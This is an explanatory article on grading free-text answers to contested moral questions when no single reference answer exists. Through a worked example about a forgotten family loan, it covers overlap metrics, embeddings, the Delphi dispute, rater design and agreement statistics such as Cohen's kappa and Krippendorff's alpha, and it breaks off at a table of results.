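# Evaluating open-ended answers to moral questions when no single reference answer exists

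## Why open-ended moral answers are hard to grade

A moral question asks what someone ought to do, and an open-ended answer responds in free text. Ethics teachers mark such answers, survey researchers collect them in bulk, and developers of AI systems need to know whether their products give good advice. All of them have difficulty when the question is contested, meaning that informed people give conflicting answers which others accept as defensible, because they then have no answer key to mark against.

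A small family question illustrates the problem and is short enough to work through with numbers. Someone asks, "My brother lent me money and has forgotten it. He is well off and I am short. Must I remind him?" Suppose three people have already written reference answers for comparison, and two new answers need to be graded.

| Label | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference A | "You should tell your brother about the loan." | Remind him |
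| Reference B | "Be honest and offer to repay in parts." | Remind him |
| Reference C | "No, he has forgotten and you need the money." | Keep quiet |
| Answer P | "Yes, be honest with him and offer to repay." | Remind him |
| Answer Q | "You should not tell your brother about the loan." | Keep quiet |

The verdict is the final judgement in an answer, not the reasons for it. Reference C gives reasons (he has forgotten, you need the money), while Answer Q gives none.

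### How a factual answer gets its grade

Graders of factual questions normally rely on an answer key. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 short questions to test what language models know. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes answers by repeating that prediction. For a question about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, the key is June 24, 1896. An AI judge, which is a language model used in place of a human rater, compares each reply with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model with 40 right, 40 wrong and 20 not attempted out of 100 has rates of 40% and 50%, and so a score of about 44%.

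Differences in wording do little harm when there is an answer key, because the people who write the grading instructions can specify which variations to accept. For a key of 120,000, the instructions in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) count 115k and 124k as correct and 113k as incorrect. They also allow several spellings of a Korean name. Some replies are still hard to grade. Haas and colleagues had an AI judge grade each reply ten times, then read the replies on which its grades varied most. One of these gave 180 stars per hour when the key was 200. For numerical questions, they replaced a general rounding rule with an explicit acceptable range. They removed non-numerical questions whose sources pointed to more than one distinct answer. That check for conflicting or unclear answers cut the set from 1,218 questions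 to 1,117.

That last repair doesn't work in ethics, because removing every question with more than one defensible answer would remove all the contested questions. Keeping them and choosing one reference answer as the key is hardly better. P is correct and Q incorrect if the key is Reference A, but the grades swap if it is Reference C. Many people would consider a third reply, "That depends on whether he really wants it back", the most sensible of the three. It would probably get no credit under either key, because the three-way rule, as *Cortex* (2026) states it, counts answers that profess ignorance or are too vague as "not attempted".

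Most evaluations still use answer keys. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standardised tests, for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 40.7% used only exact matching. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, and ten tested whether a verdict fell within an acceptable range.

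That standard often comes from polling people. Suppose ten raters judge the loan question, and six say "remind him" while four say "keep quiet". The majority label, the category most raters chose, is "remind him", so Q is marked wrong even though four of the ten raters gave the same verdict. Snoswell and colleagues object that different ways of combining judgements produce different results, and that nothing settles which way is right. Philosophers dispute whether there is a moral truth independent of the votes, but its existence would not help a grader who cannot consult it. Graders can still reject some answers. Snoswell and colleagues exempt extreme cases from their objection, and almost any rater would reject a reply that advised the borrower to burgle the brother's house.

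### Where the many answers come from

Long, freely worded answers can still be gradable. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates factoid questions, whose answers must contain particular facts, from non-factoid ones, and both kinds can call for free text. The answer to "List the five tallest mountains and their average height" may be a paragraph, but a grader can check it point by point. Contested moral questions are harder to grade because people weigh values differently, the question leaves out facts, and the same position can be worded in countless ways. A grader has to handle each of these problems differently.

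The most obvious source of disagreement is differing values. *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Someone who holds that killing is never acceptable says no, while a utilitarian, who seeks the greatest good for the greatest number, says yes, and neither has misread the case. On a smaller scale, one person may put honesty between brothers first while another puts the borrower's need first. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) presents such disagreement as a legitimate difference between moral frameworks that should be distinguished from error.

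People can also disagree because a question leaves out facts, and their answers can look the same as if they disagreed about values. The loan question leaves out the sum. It is also unclear whether "short" means skipping a holiday or missing the rent, and how the asker knows that the brother has forgotten, since he may be tactfully letting the matter drop. Two people with identical values can fill these gaps differently and reach opposite verdicts.

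Some experimental evidence indicates that such details matter. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. Replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member, raised the rate at which people chose the rule-breaking option by 12.2 percentage points. Describing suffering vividly raised it by 10.5 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised it by 8.3. The first result is the best evidence that missing facts matter, because replacing the stranger changes the situation itself. Vivid descriptions mostly change how the situation strikes the reader, so that result is better evidence about the effect of phrasing. The sample is small and the choices were binary, but shifts of this size could easily reverse a narrow majority among raters. Only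 3 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information before judging.

Wording is the least philosophical of the three and the hardest for automatic methods to handle. Answer P gives the same verdict as Reference A without sharing a single word with it, while Answer Q repeats every word of Reference A but reverses the verdict by adding "not".

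In practice, the three are mixed. *Modeling Ambiguity, Subjectivity, and Diverging Viewpoints in Opinion Question Answering Systems* (Wan and McAuley, 2016) considers a shopper's question about whether a certain lens is good for a certain camera. The answer depends partly on fact (whether the lens fits), partly on opinion, and partly on whether the asker is an expert, a beginner or on a budget. The answer to "Must I remind him?" depends on a similar mix.

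The same causes also lead raters to disagree when they judge the answers. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) traces disagreement among raters to an unclear task, an input that lacks context, or the rater's own attitudes and experience. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) identify similar causes and add raters who fail to follow the instructions and unsuitable raters, such as an AI system filling in a survey of human preferences. How often each cause occurs depends on the material. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work by Sandri and colleagues in which subjectivity was the dominant source of disagreement over offensive language, ahead of sloppiness, ambiguity and missing information.

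The right fix depends on why raters disagree. If they cannot tell whether they are grading the verdict or the reasoning, the organiser should rewrite the instructions. If they are guessing at the size of the loan, the organiser should add the sum to the question. Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions when raters disagree because of their values, but this has limits. The organiser can ask raters to judge whether an answer is defensible instead of whether they agree with it. The organiser can also tell them that honesty outweighs need, but then they will agree only because the organiser has answered the moral question for them.

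### Text as numbers

Most automatic methods need some measure of how alike two texts are. A common one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them or more, that a language model computes for a piece of text, and the training of the model tends to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

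The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

Plain word counts give a simple example. Reference A has eight different words, each occurring once, so its vector has length √8. Answer Q has the same eight words plus "not", so its vector has length √9. The products of their matching counts add up to 8, so their similarity is 8 / (√8 × √9), or about 0.94. Reference A and Answer P share no words, so their similarity is 0, the lowest possible score, even though Answer P agrees with Reference A and Answer Q contradicts it.

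Embeddings partly fix this because they reflect how words are used, not just how they are spelled. "Repay" and "loan", for example, appear in similar contexts. But embeddings are still better at matching subjects than at matching answers. Haas and colleagues used them to find near-duplicate questions, with a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.77. The questions they discarded included one on the founding of Motavita in Colombia and one on the founding of Turbo, also in Colombia, although the right answers are 1816 and 1840. Matching by subject is useful for removing repetitive questions, but it could mislead a grader, since two answers about telling a brother about a loan share a subject even if they reach opposite conclusions.

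### Methods borrowed from easier problems

Few of the standard methods for evaluating open-ended answers began in ethics. Bang and colleagues describe four families of these methods in the background to their study, in which human raters compared a model's answers to ethical quandaries with a newspaper ethics column. Each family was developed for a task in which variety among answers was either harmless or the subject of study.

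Overlap metrics, formulas that score an answer by its similarity to one or more reference answers, come from machine translation. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote that human evaluation of translations could take months and required labour that could not be reused. They proposed an automatic "understudy" for the human judges, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with the reference translations and penalises translations that are too short. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), BLEU has been the standard measure in that field for over two decades. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same kind of counting to summaries, with ideal summaries by human writers as the references. A sentence can be translated in many ways, so extra references help, but those references all mean roughly the same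 thing. References A and C contradict each other, and adding more references like them will not resolve the contradiction.

Classification comes from question answering tasks where a system can choose from a fixed list of answers. Bang and colleagues give medical questions and questions about pictures as examples. The loan question fits such a list if the categories are "remind him" and "keep quiet", but these leave out Reference B's suggestion of paying in parts.

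Score prediction comes from exam marking. A program is trained on answers that examiners have already marked and learns to predict the mark for a new one. The predictions are useful only if the original marks reflect the quality of the answers. If the examiners disagreed about the loan because their values differ, the program learns that disagreement, or the average of their views, along with whatever they know about good reasoning.

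Topic modelling groups texts by theme without labels set in advance, which helps survey researchers handle thousands of written replies. Unlike the other three families, it describes a collection of answers and does not grade them. Given 100 answers to the loan question, a topic model might find one cluster about honesty, another about need and a third about keeping the peace in the family. A researcher could also report that 60 of the 100 favour reminding the brother.

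It is easy to confuse estimating how opinion is distributed with judging how well an answer is reasoned. For subjective questions, Wan and McAuley define an accurate response as one that correctly estimates the distribution of views, which is a sound target for a system that reports opinion. But a system could estimate a 60–40 split between P and Q exactly without establishing which is better reasoned. An answer's rarity doesn't count against it either, since the most careful of a hundred replies may defend a view that only three people hold.

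### Reliability and validity

Two concepts from measurement theory apply to all of these methods. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random errors to lower reliability and systematic errors to lower validity. A rater who gives Answer P four points on Monday and two on Friday is unreliable. A program that awards one point per word is perfectly reliable, because it will give Answer P nine points every time, but its scores have no validity as a measure of moral reasoning.

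High agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are measuring the right thing because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, they can all misread the concept in the same way. Five people told to grade the reasoning may all mark down a well-argued case for keeping quiet because none of them would keep quiet. Fluency can also mislead raters. According to a UAB account of a *Nature* paper by Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, moral competence takes more than plausible-sounding advice, and current tests fall short of proving it.

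The reliability of grades limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate for them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states that the observed correlation between a measure and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If grades for moral answers have a reliability of 0.49, their correlation with expert opinion or any other criterion can be at most 0.70, however well chosen the grading scheme is.

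Contested questions complicate the usual way of estimating that number. Researchers mostly compare different raters and treat disagreement as noise, but a rater who always puts honesty first and a rater who always puts need first may each be consistent. Asking the same person to grade the same answer again some weeks later helps to separate settled differences from carelessness. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computational linguistics.

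## Deciding what a good answer is

Evaluators have to decide what the score should measure before they collect any grades. People mean at least six different things when they call a moral answer good, and these meanings can lead to different judgments of the same answer, even when the question is only about a forgotten loan. Answers P and Q are too short to show all the differences, so a third answer will help.

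Answer R: "He may never miss the money, and you need it. But it is his and he trusted you, so tell him and ask for time to pay."

### Six possible targets

Graders can score an answer by whether it reaches the right verdict. This is easy to do and penalizes fluent advice to do the wrong thing, but it assumes that the question has a right answer and that the grader knows it. If the borrower must speak up, P and R pass, Q fails, and R gets no extra credit for its reasons.

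A grader who doubts their own judgement might defer to an expert. Bang and colleagues used 1,295 readers' questions and philosophers' answers from the *New York Times* Ethicist column. A philosopher has usually thought about more cases than the grader and may notice what others miss. Deferring to the columnist makes sense only if moral expertise exists, this columnist has it, and another columnist would have said much the same. If the columnist had written Reference B, P would score highest because it gives nearly the same advice in nearly the same words. An answer that improved on the column would lose marks for departing from it. This is a practical worry because UAB quotes May as saying that many ordinary people now prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to the column's, although their preference doesn't prove that the AI's reasoning is better.

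Graders can also score the reasoning instead of the verdict. MINT Research Lab, a group at Johns Hopkins University, defends this choice because reasonable people disagree about verdicts and plausibly disagree less about what makes reasoning good. R scores well by this standard, and Q, which offers no reasons, scores badly. Reference C might outscore P because it at least argues for its verdict. This approach assumes that people can agree on what counts as a good reason while disagreeing about the conclusion, which is true only to an extent. For example, someone who thinks debts are sacred won't accept "you need the money" as a reason at all.

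R also scores highest on coverage, the share of distinct viewpoints that an answer represents, because it mentions both the need and the ownership. Bang and colleagues used multiple perspectives as a criterion, along with coherence and justification, because they consider one-sided moral rulings from an AI system unsafe. Their raters found more than one perspective in only about 67% of the columnists' answers, so an answer can match an expert's closely and still score poorly on coverage. Coverage is a suitable measure only when several views deserve a hearing, as they do for the loan but not for burglary. Using it for both kinds of question rewards false balance.

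A survey researcher would naturally judge an answer by how well it matches what a population thinks, which requires no assumption about moral truth. No single answer can match a 60–40 split, but if most people say "remind him", an evaluator who must pick one answer would pick P or R.

The developer of an advice product might care most about usefulness to the asker. The borrower can act on the suggestion in R tomorrow, and a reply with a question about whether repayment would leave too little for rent might be even more useful. But an asker who hopes for permission to keep quiet may find Q the most useful. An evaluator who measures usefulness therefore has to decide whether it means that the asker leaves satisfied or makes a better decision. The second meaning again raises the question of what a better decision is.

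What counts as a good answer should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. An ethics teacher has good reason to grade the reasoning, and a pollster has good reason to grade how closely the answer matches public opinion. For an advice product, it makes sense to grade both reasoning and usefulness, provided that graders also reject verdicts that nobody could defend.

### Whether ethics can have an answer key

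LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. They define a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, and the metric needs a ground truth to compare outputs with. In ethics, that ground truth would have to be a body of moral facts that are true regardless of what anyone thinks and that the benchmark's makers can know. Moral realists believe moral facts exist. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that such claims try to state facts and are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side in this dispute, but they object that benchmark makers assume realism without arguing for it.

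LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose who should die when a self-driving car could not avoid an accident. A developer could score a car's choices by how closely they match the average player's. The score would measure agreement with the players, and anyone who called the car ethical on that basis would be inferring what ought to happen from what people say. They add that philosophers construct dilemmas to expose tensions between theories, so by design the dilemmas have no right answer.

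They also have a fallback argument, which doesn't depend on metaethics, that no dataset can include all of the endlessly many possible situations, and the rare ones do occur. This is a good reason not to certify a system as ethical because it passed a test, but a much weaker reason not to grade a particular answer, which is all that an examiner or a survey researcher wants to do.

The metaethical argument is harder to dismiss, but one reply is that some moral questions are settled for practical purposes. A person may believe, as a matter of theory, that "burglary is wrong" is not strictly true and still never advise anyone to commit burglary. Graders need only that practical agreement. Such questions are settled only for now, because agreement can be mistaken, as it was when whole societies accepted slavery.

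The other reply is that reasoning can be better or worse whichever verdict it reaches. An answer misreads the case if it treats the loan as a gift, and it contradicts itself if it puts honesty above everything and then recommends a lie. Realists and their opponents can agree that both are faults. Neither reply justifies presenting a score as a measure of ethics itself, and LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead, and saying which values and whose. An evaluator who has chosen one of the six targets and labels the score accordingly has mostly met their objection.

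### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi shows what happens when that label is unclear. The Allen Institute for AI released the system to the public in October 2021. Users typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors quickly got worse verdicts, including racist and pro-genocidal ones and one that it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. Within days, a disclaimer was added to the website.

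Critics responded the next month with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and Talat, Blix and colleagues published a fuller version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). The critics objected to the task itself, whatever the outputs. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. The average moral opinion may be a common prejudice. They give the example of hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe.

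Talat and colleagues also rejected the developers' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of people's moral beliefs. Telling users "it's wrong" is prescriptive, whatever the developers intended. A system that must return one ruling also cannot do justice to conflicting opinions, which a survey can simply record. They feared that automated rulings would shut off the debate through which moral views change, and that nobody would clearly be answerable for the rulings.

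*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the developers' position at length. They still describe Delphi as a predictor of US participants' moral judgements, and say that publishing its 1.7 million training judgements doesn't imply endorsing them. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's judgements of many cases. Rawls later held that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi lacks this second step. On new examples, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched them 79.5% of the time without being given examples to learn from, though Delphi had the advantage of training on judgements from the same collection.

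They also tested Delphi for prejudice, using about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi wrongly disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or came from a region in conflict. Extra training data on social justice cut the figure to 0.7%. In another version, they combined Delphi's predictions with ten explicit moral principles.

The 92.8% is good evidence that Delphi could predict the opinions of a mostly white and educated group of American crowdworkers. Talat and colleagues could accept that, since they grant that such a model might at best reproduce a poll of the people who supplied its data. But the figure is no evidence that Delphi's verdicts were right. The developers themselves used a standard other than popular opinion when they tested Delphi on human rights, since they counted a disagreement with those rights as an error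 whatever the crowd thought. A separate weakness is that a single verdict such as "You should tell him" doesn't show whether 60% or 99% of people agree.

### The case against grading verdicts alone

Snoswell and colleagues argue that a more representative crowd would not solve the problem. Even a perfect sample's judgements have to be combined into one standard, and the combined judgements can contradict each other even when each rater is consistent. In the loan question, for example, suppose three raters all accept that the borrower must remind the brother if and only if the money is still owed and the borrower can cope with repaying it.

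| | Is the money still owed? | Can the borrower cope? | Must the borrower remind him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments break the rule even though each rater follows it. An answer that agreed with the majority on both grounds and drew the conclusion that follows from them would be marked wrong.

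Snoswell and colleagues would rather require AI systems to be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society require of each other. In their view, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. They value this standard mainly because it makes cooperation possible. Two people who disagree about the loan can still predict and trust each other if both meet it.

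Under this proposal, P and Q would probably both pass on the verdict, but Q would lose marks for giving no reasons. Grading would still require moral judgement, because somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable and which cases are morally similar. That judgement is easier, though, since people who can't agree on whether to remind the brother can usually agree that both options are defensible.

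In a survey of 69 papers, 68 tested models' verdicts, but only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict.

### Performance and competence

That last gap is central to the 2026 *Nature* paper by May and the Google DeepMind researchers. As UAB explains it, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Answer R might come from weighing need against ownership, or equally from imitating the many advice columns in a model's training data. Language models have in effect memorised the standard test questions and the published commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of competence.

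The paper proposes tests that make imitation harder. Evaluators would write new questions designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the asker wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Evaluators would also vary the wording and format of each scenario, and change details that matter morally as well as details that don't. Lying to a spouse becomes more acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party, but not when it happens on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. For the loan, raising the sum from $20 to $20,000 could reasonably change the answer, while changing the brother's name should not. The researchers don't think a clever test can deal with differences between cultures, and suggest that these may need separate evaluations.

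Evidence supports the worry about wording. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the pessimism has gone too far. They divide moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They used philosophers' checklists from *MoReBench*, which grades the reasoning because its dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. Free-text answers from three leading models scored 68% to 72% against the checklists. When the same models wrote their own checklists, these captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, so part of the low score came from the task and not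 from ignorance. But a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86% this way, although its free-text answers scored only 54%. Since a small model kept up with the best ones, writing checklists probably measures the ability to list considerations but doesn't measure much of the ability to weigh them, which Zhu and Lazar treat as the more advanced skill.

An evaluator who only has to grade R can ignore where it came from, because it is equally good advice no matter who or what produced it. Competence matters when the evaluator has to predict how the same system will answer the next question.

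### Separating clear cases from dilemmas

Whichever target the evaluator picks, they should treat verdicts on clear cases differently from verdicts on contested questions, so they need to sort the questions first. One workable way is to show each question, without the answers being evaluated, to a panel of people with varied backgrounds. Each panellist gives a verdict, says whether an informed person could defend the opposite verdict, and names any missing fact that would change their mind. If many panellists name the same fact, the organiser adds it to the question and asks again.

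Suppose 20 people screen three questions. The organiser decided beforehand to call a question clear if at least 90% of the people find the opposite verdict indefensible, and contested if at least half find it defensible.

| Question | Verdicts | Opposite verdict defensible | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I break into my brother's house to destroy the record of the loan? | 20 no | 1 of 20 | Clear |
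| May I tell him I have already repaid it? | 18 no, 2 yes | 7 of 20 | Borderline |
| Must I remind him of it? | 12 yes, 8 no | 15 of 20 | Contested |

The cutoffs are a matter of convention, but the organiser should fix them before seeing any answers, to avoid moving awkward questions between groups.

Counting verdicts alone would be simpler but riskier, especially with a small panel. If opinion on a question splits 60–40, three randomly chosen people will all give the same verdict 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the question will look clear when it isn't. With ten people, the figure falls to 0.6%. A larger panel doesn't protect against a prejudice that its members share, so their backgrounds matter. The organiser can also invite outsiders to argue against a unanimous verdict and reopen the question if the argument is serious.

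Pooling the scores for clear and contested questions would waste the effort of separating them. On a test with 70 clear questions and 30 contested ones, scored by agreement with the majority, one system might agree on 69 of the clear questions and 15 of the contested ones, and another on 60 and 24. Both would score 84%, but the second would have given ten answers that almost nobody would defend, and the first only one. The second system's higher score on the contested questions would show only that it sided with the majority more often. Graders would have to read its reasons to learn whether those answers were better.

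## Asking people to judge the answers

Once an evaluator has chosen a target and sorted the questions, people have to judge the answers. Factors unrelated to ethics can bias their judgements. Some raters favour whichever answer comes first, and others mark an answer down because it sounds like a machine. Good study design prevents much of this bias, but it has to be in place before rating starts.

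### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Raters can score each answer separately, say from 1 to 7, or read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used both formats in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column. People who scored single answers found the two sources about equally useful, while those who saw both answers chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

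A forced choice between two answers can detect a slight preference that a seven-point scale misses because one person's 5 is another's 6. But it doesn't show how good either answer is, since one is chosen even when both are terrible. A developer who wants to know whether advice is good enough to release therefore needs ratings as well.

When several systems compete, evaluators often convert the choices into one scale with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system *i* a strength β and assumes that

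P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*i* − β*j*))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.4 gives the stronger one about a 60% chance. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) used this model to compare the moral reasoning of AI systems and people. For each pair of answers, they asked separately which one was better at identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a clear conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. A rater who would keep quiet about the loan can therefore still credit Answer R with better reasons than Answer Q.

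Forcing people to choose between two verdicts can exaggerate their disagreement. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options, a compromise and a new way of framing the conflict, to each of 307 two-sided dilemmas. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. Borrowers on both sides of the loan question might similarly choose "Tell him, but ask for time to pay."

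### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Raters shouldn't know who wrote an answer, because the name alone changes their judgement. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups in their main experiment. The first group read only the dilemmas and chose an AI over a human expert as their adviser 27.4% of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

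Only the label differed between the last two groups, so the gap of 6.9 percentage points is good evidence of its effect. The jump from 27.4% is harder to interpret because the first group said whom they would ask, while the others said which text was more useful. The change of question may explain part of the jump.

Removing the label doesn't stop raters from guessing whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 230 people read short justifications for moral and non-moral choices, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5 models. Raters earned a small bonus for each source they identified correctly, and were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for a later one. They agreed less with texts they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was.

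Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but raters were guessing who wrote each answer, and disliking an answer may have led some of them to guess that a machine wrote it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI to be more utilitarian and trust it less for that. If an answer counts the lives saved, raters could therefore agree with it less because of its content, its suspected author, or both.

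Evaluators can make it harder for raters to guess the source of each answer by matching the answers' length and format. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. It also makes sense to ask raters to guess the sources after they have finished grading, so that the guessing doesn't affect the grades.

The order of the answers also matters, because some raters may always click the same side. Suppose 10% of raters always click the left-hand answer and the rest split evenly between P and Q. P wins 55% of the choices if it is always on the left, even though it is no better than Q, and 50% if the sides alternate. Kilov and colleagues reversed the order for half of their scenarios. They also dropped people who had picked the same side throughout, two in their first experiment and eleven in their second.

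### Choosing the raters

The choice of raters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Measuring how the public sees an answer requires a sample of the public. Philosophers are well suited to judging reasoning because they have practice spotting contradictions and missing premises. People who have owed money to a relative can judge whether advice about raising a forgotten debt is useful, because they know what that situation is like, but they may sympathise too readily with the borrower. Including people who have lent money to relatives would help balance this. The evaluator should report borrowers' and lenders' ratings separately, since a combined average could misrepresent both groups.

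Hiring experts is expensive and doesn't remove the disagreement. Meincke and colleagues paid each of their ethics experts $250 and each of their online participants $15. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and ethical frameworks.

### How many raters

If a share *p* of a large population prefers an answer, the share in a random sample of *n* people typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For a true share of 60%, that is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. The majority of five raters will favour the less popular answer 32% of the time. An evaluator needs roughly 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of telling a 60–40 preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

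Kilov and colleagues did a similar calculation before their first experiment, which compared answers from seven sources on 12 scenarios. Seven sources make 21 possible pairs. Judging each pair eight times on each scenario would give them an 85.6% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 between the best and the worst source. This required 2,016 comparisons, or about 403 people making five each.

Extra raters can't make up for too few questions. If ten thousand people compared two answers about the loan, the result would be precise but would apply only to the loan. In 4 of the 20 dilemmas that Meincke and colleagues used, people who read the AI's advice favoured the AI less than people who read none. Appiah had given clear directions in those four, while the AI was more abstract. An evaluator who happened to pick only those dilemmas would have concluded that reading AI advice makes people favour the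 AI less.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. It flatters them, because some matches are luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

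Suppose Ana and Ben read 100 answers to the loan question and judge whether each one is defensible.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ana: no | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 20 = 65 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.65. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 and both would say no with probability 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, so *p*ₑ is 0.53. Kappa is (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.26, which means that 65% agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

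Kappa can also mislead by being low when raters agree on most answers. If Ana and Ben each accept 90 of the 100 answers and agree on 86, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.22. This happens whenever nearly all the answers belong in one category, so evaluators should report raw agreement next to kappa.

Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree on an answer, averaged over all the answers. When three raters split 2–1, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the share for that answer is one third. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's overall proportion.

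Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha still works when some ratings are missing, which is common when each person reads only part of a large collection. It also lets the evaluator decide how much each disagreement counts. On a seven-point scale, a common choice is the squared difference, so ratings of 6 and 7 have a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 7 have a disagreement of 36. Fleiss's kappa would count both disagreements equally.

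Agreement figures that aren't corrected for chance can mislead. Kilov and colleagues report that, on average, 72% of raters in their first experiment and 73% in their second sided with the majority on each comparison. They confirmed by simulation that this is higher than random clicking would produce. But the agreement was only modestly above chance, since eight people clicking at random would rarely split exactly 4–4 and would average about 64%.

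### When low agreement is a finding

A low kappa may reflect the questions rather than a failure by the raters. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) found this in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, where three people labeled 100 everyday dilemmas for a test of demographic bias in language models. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend on the staff bullying students and has to decide whether to report it. The raters chose an action, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also said which option would be better for the person described, in this case the friend.

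| Judgement | Fleiss's kappa | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What to do, from the dilemma alone | 0.32 | 49 of 100 |
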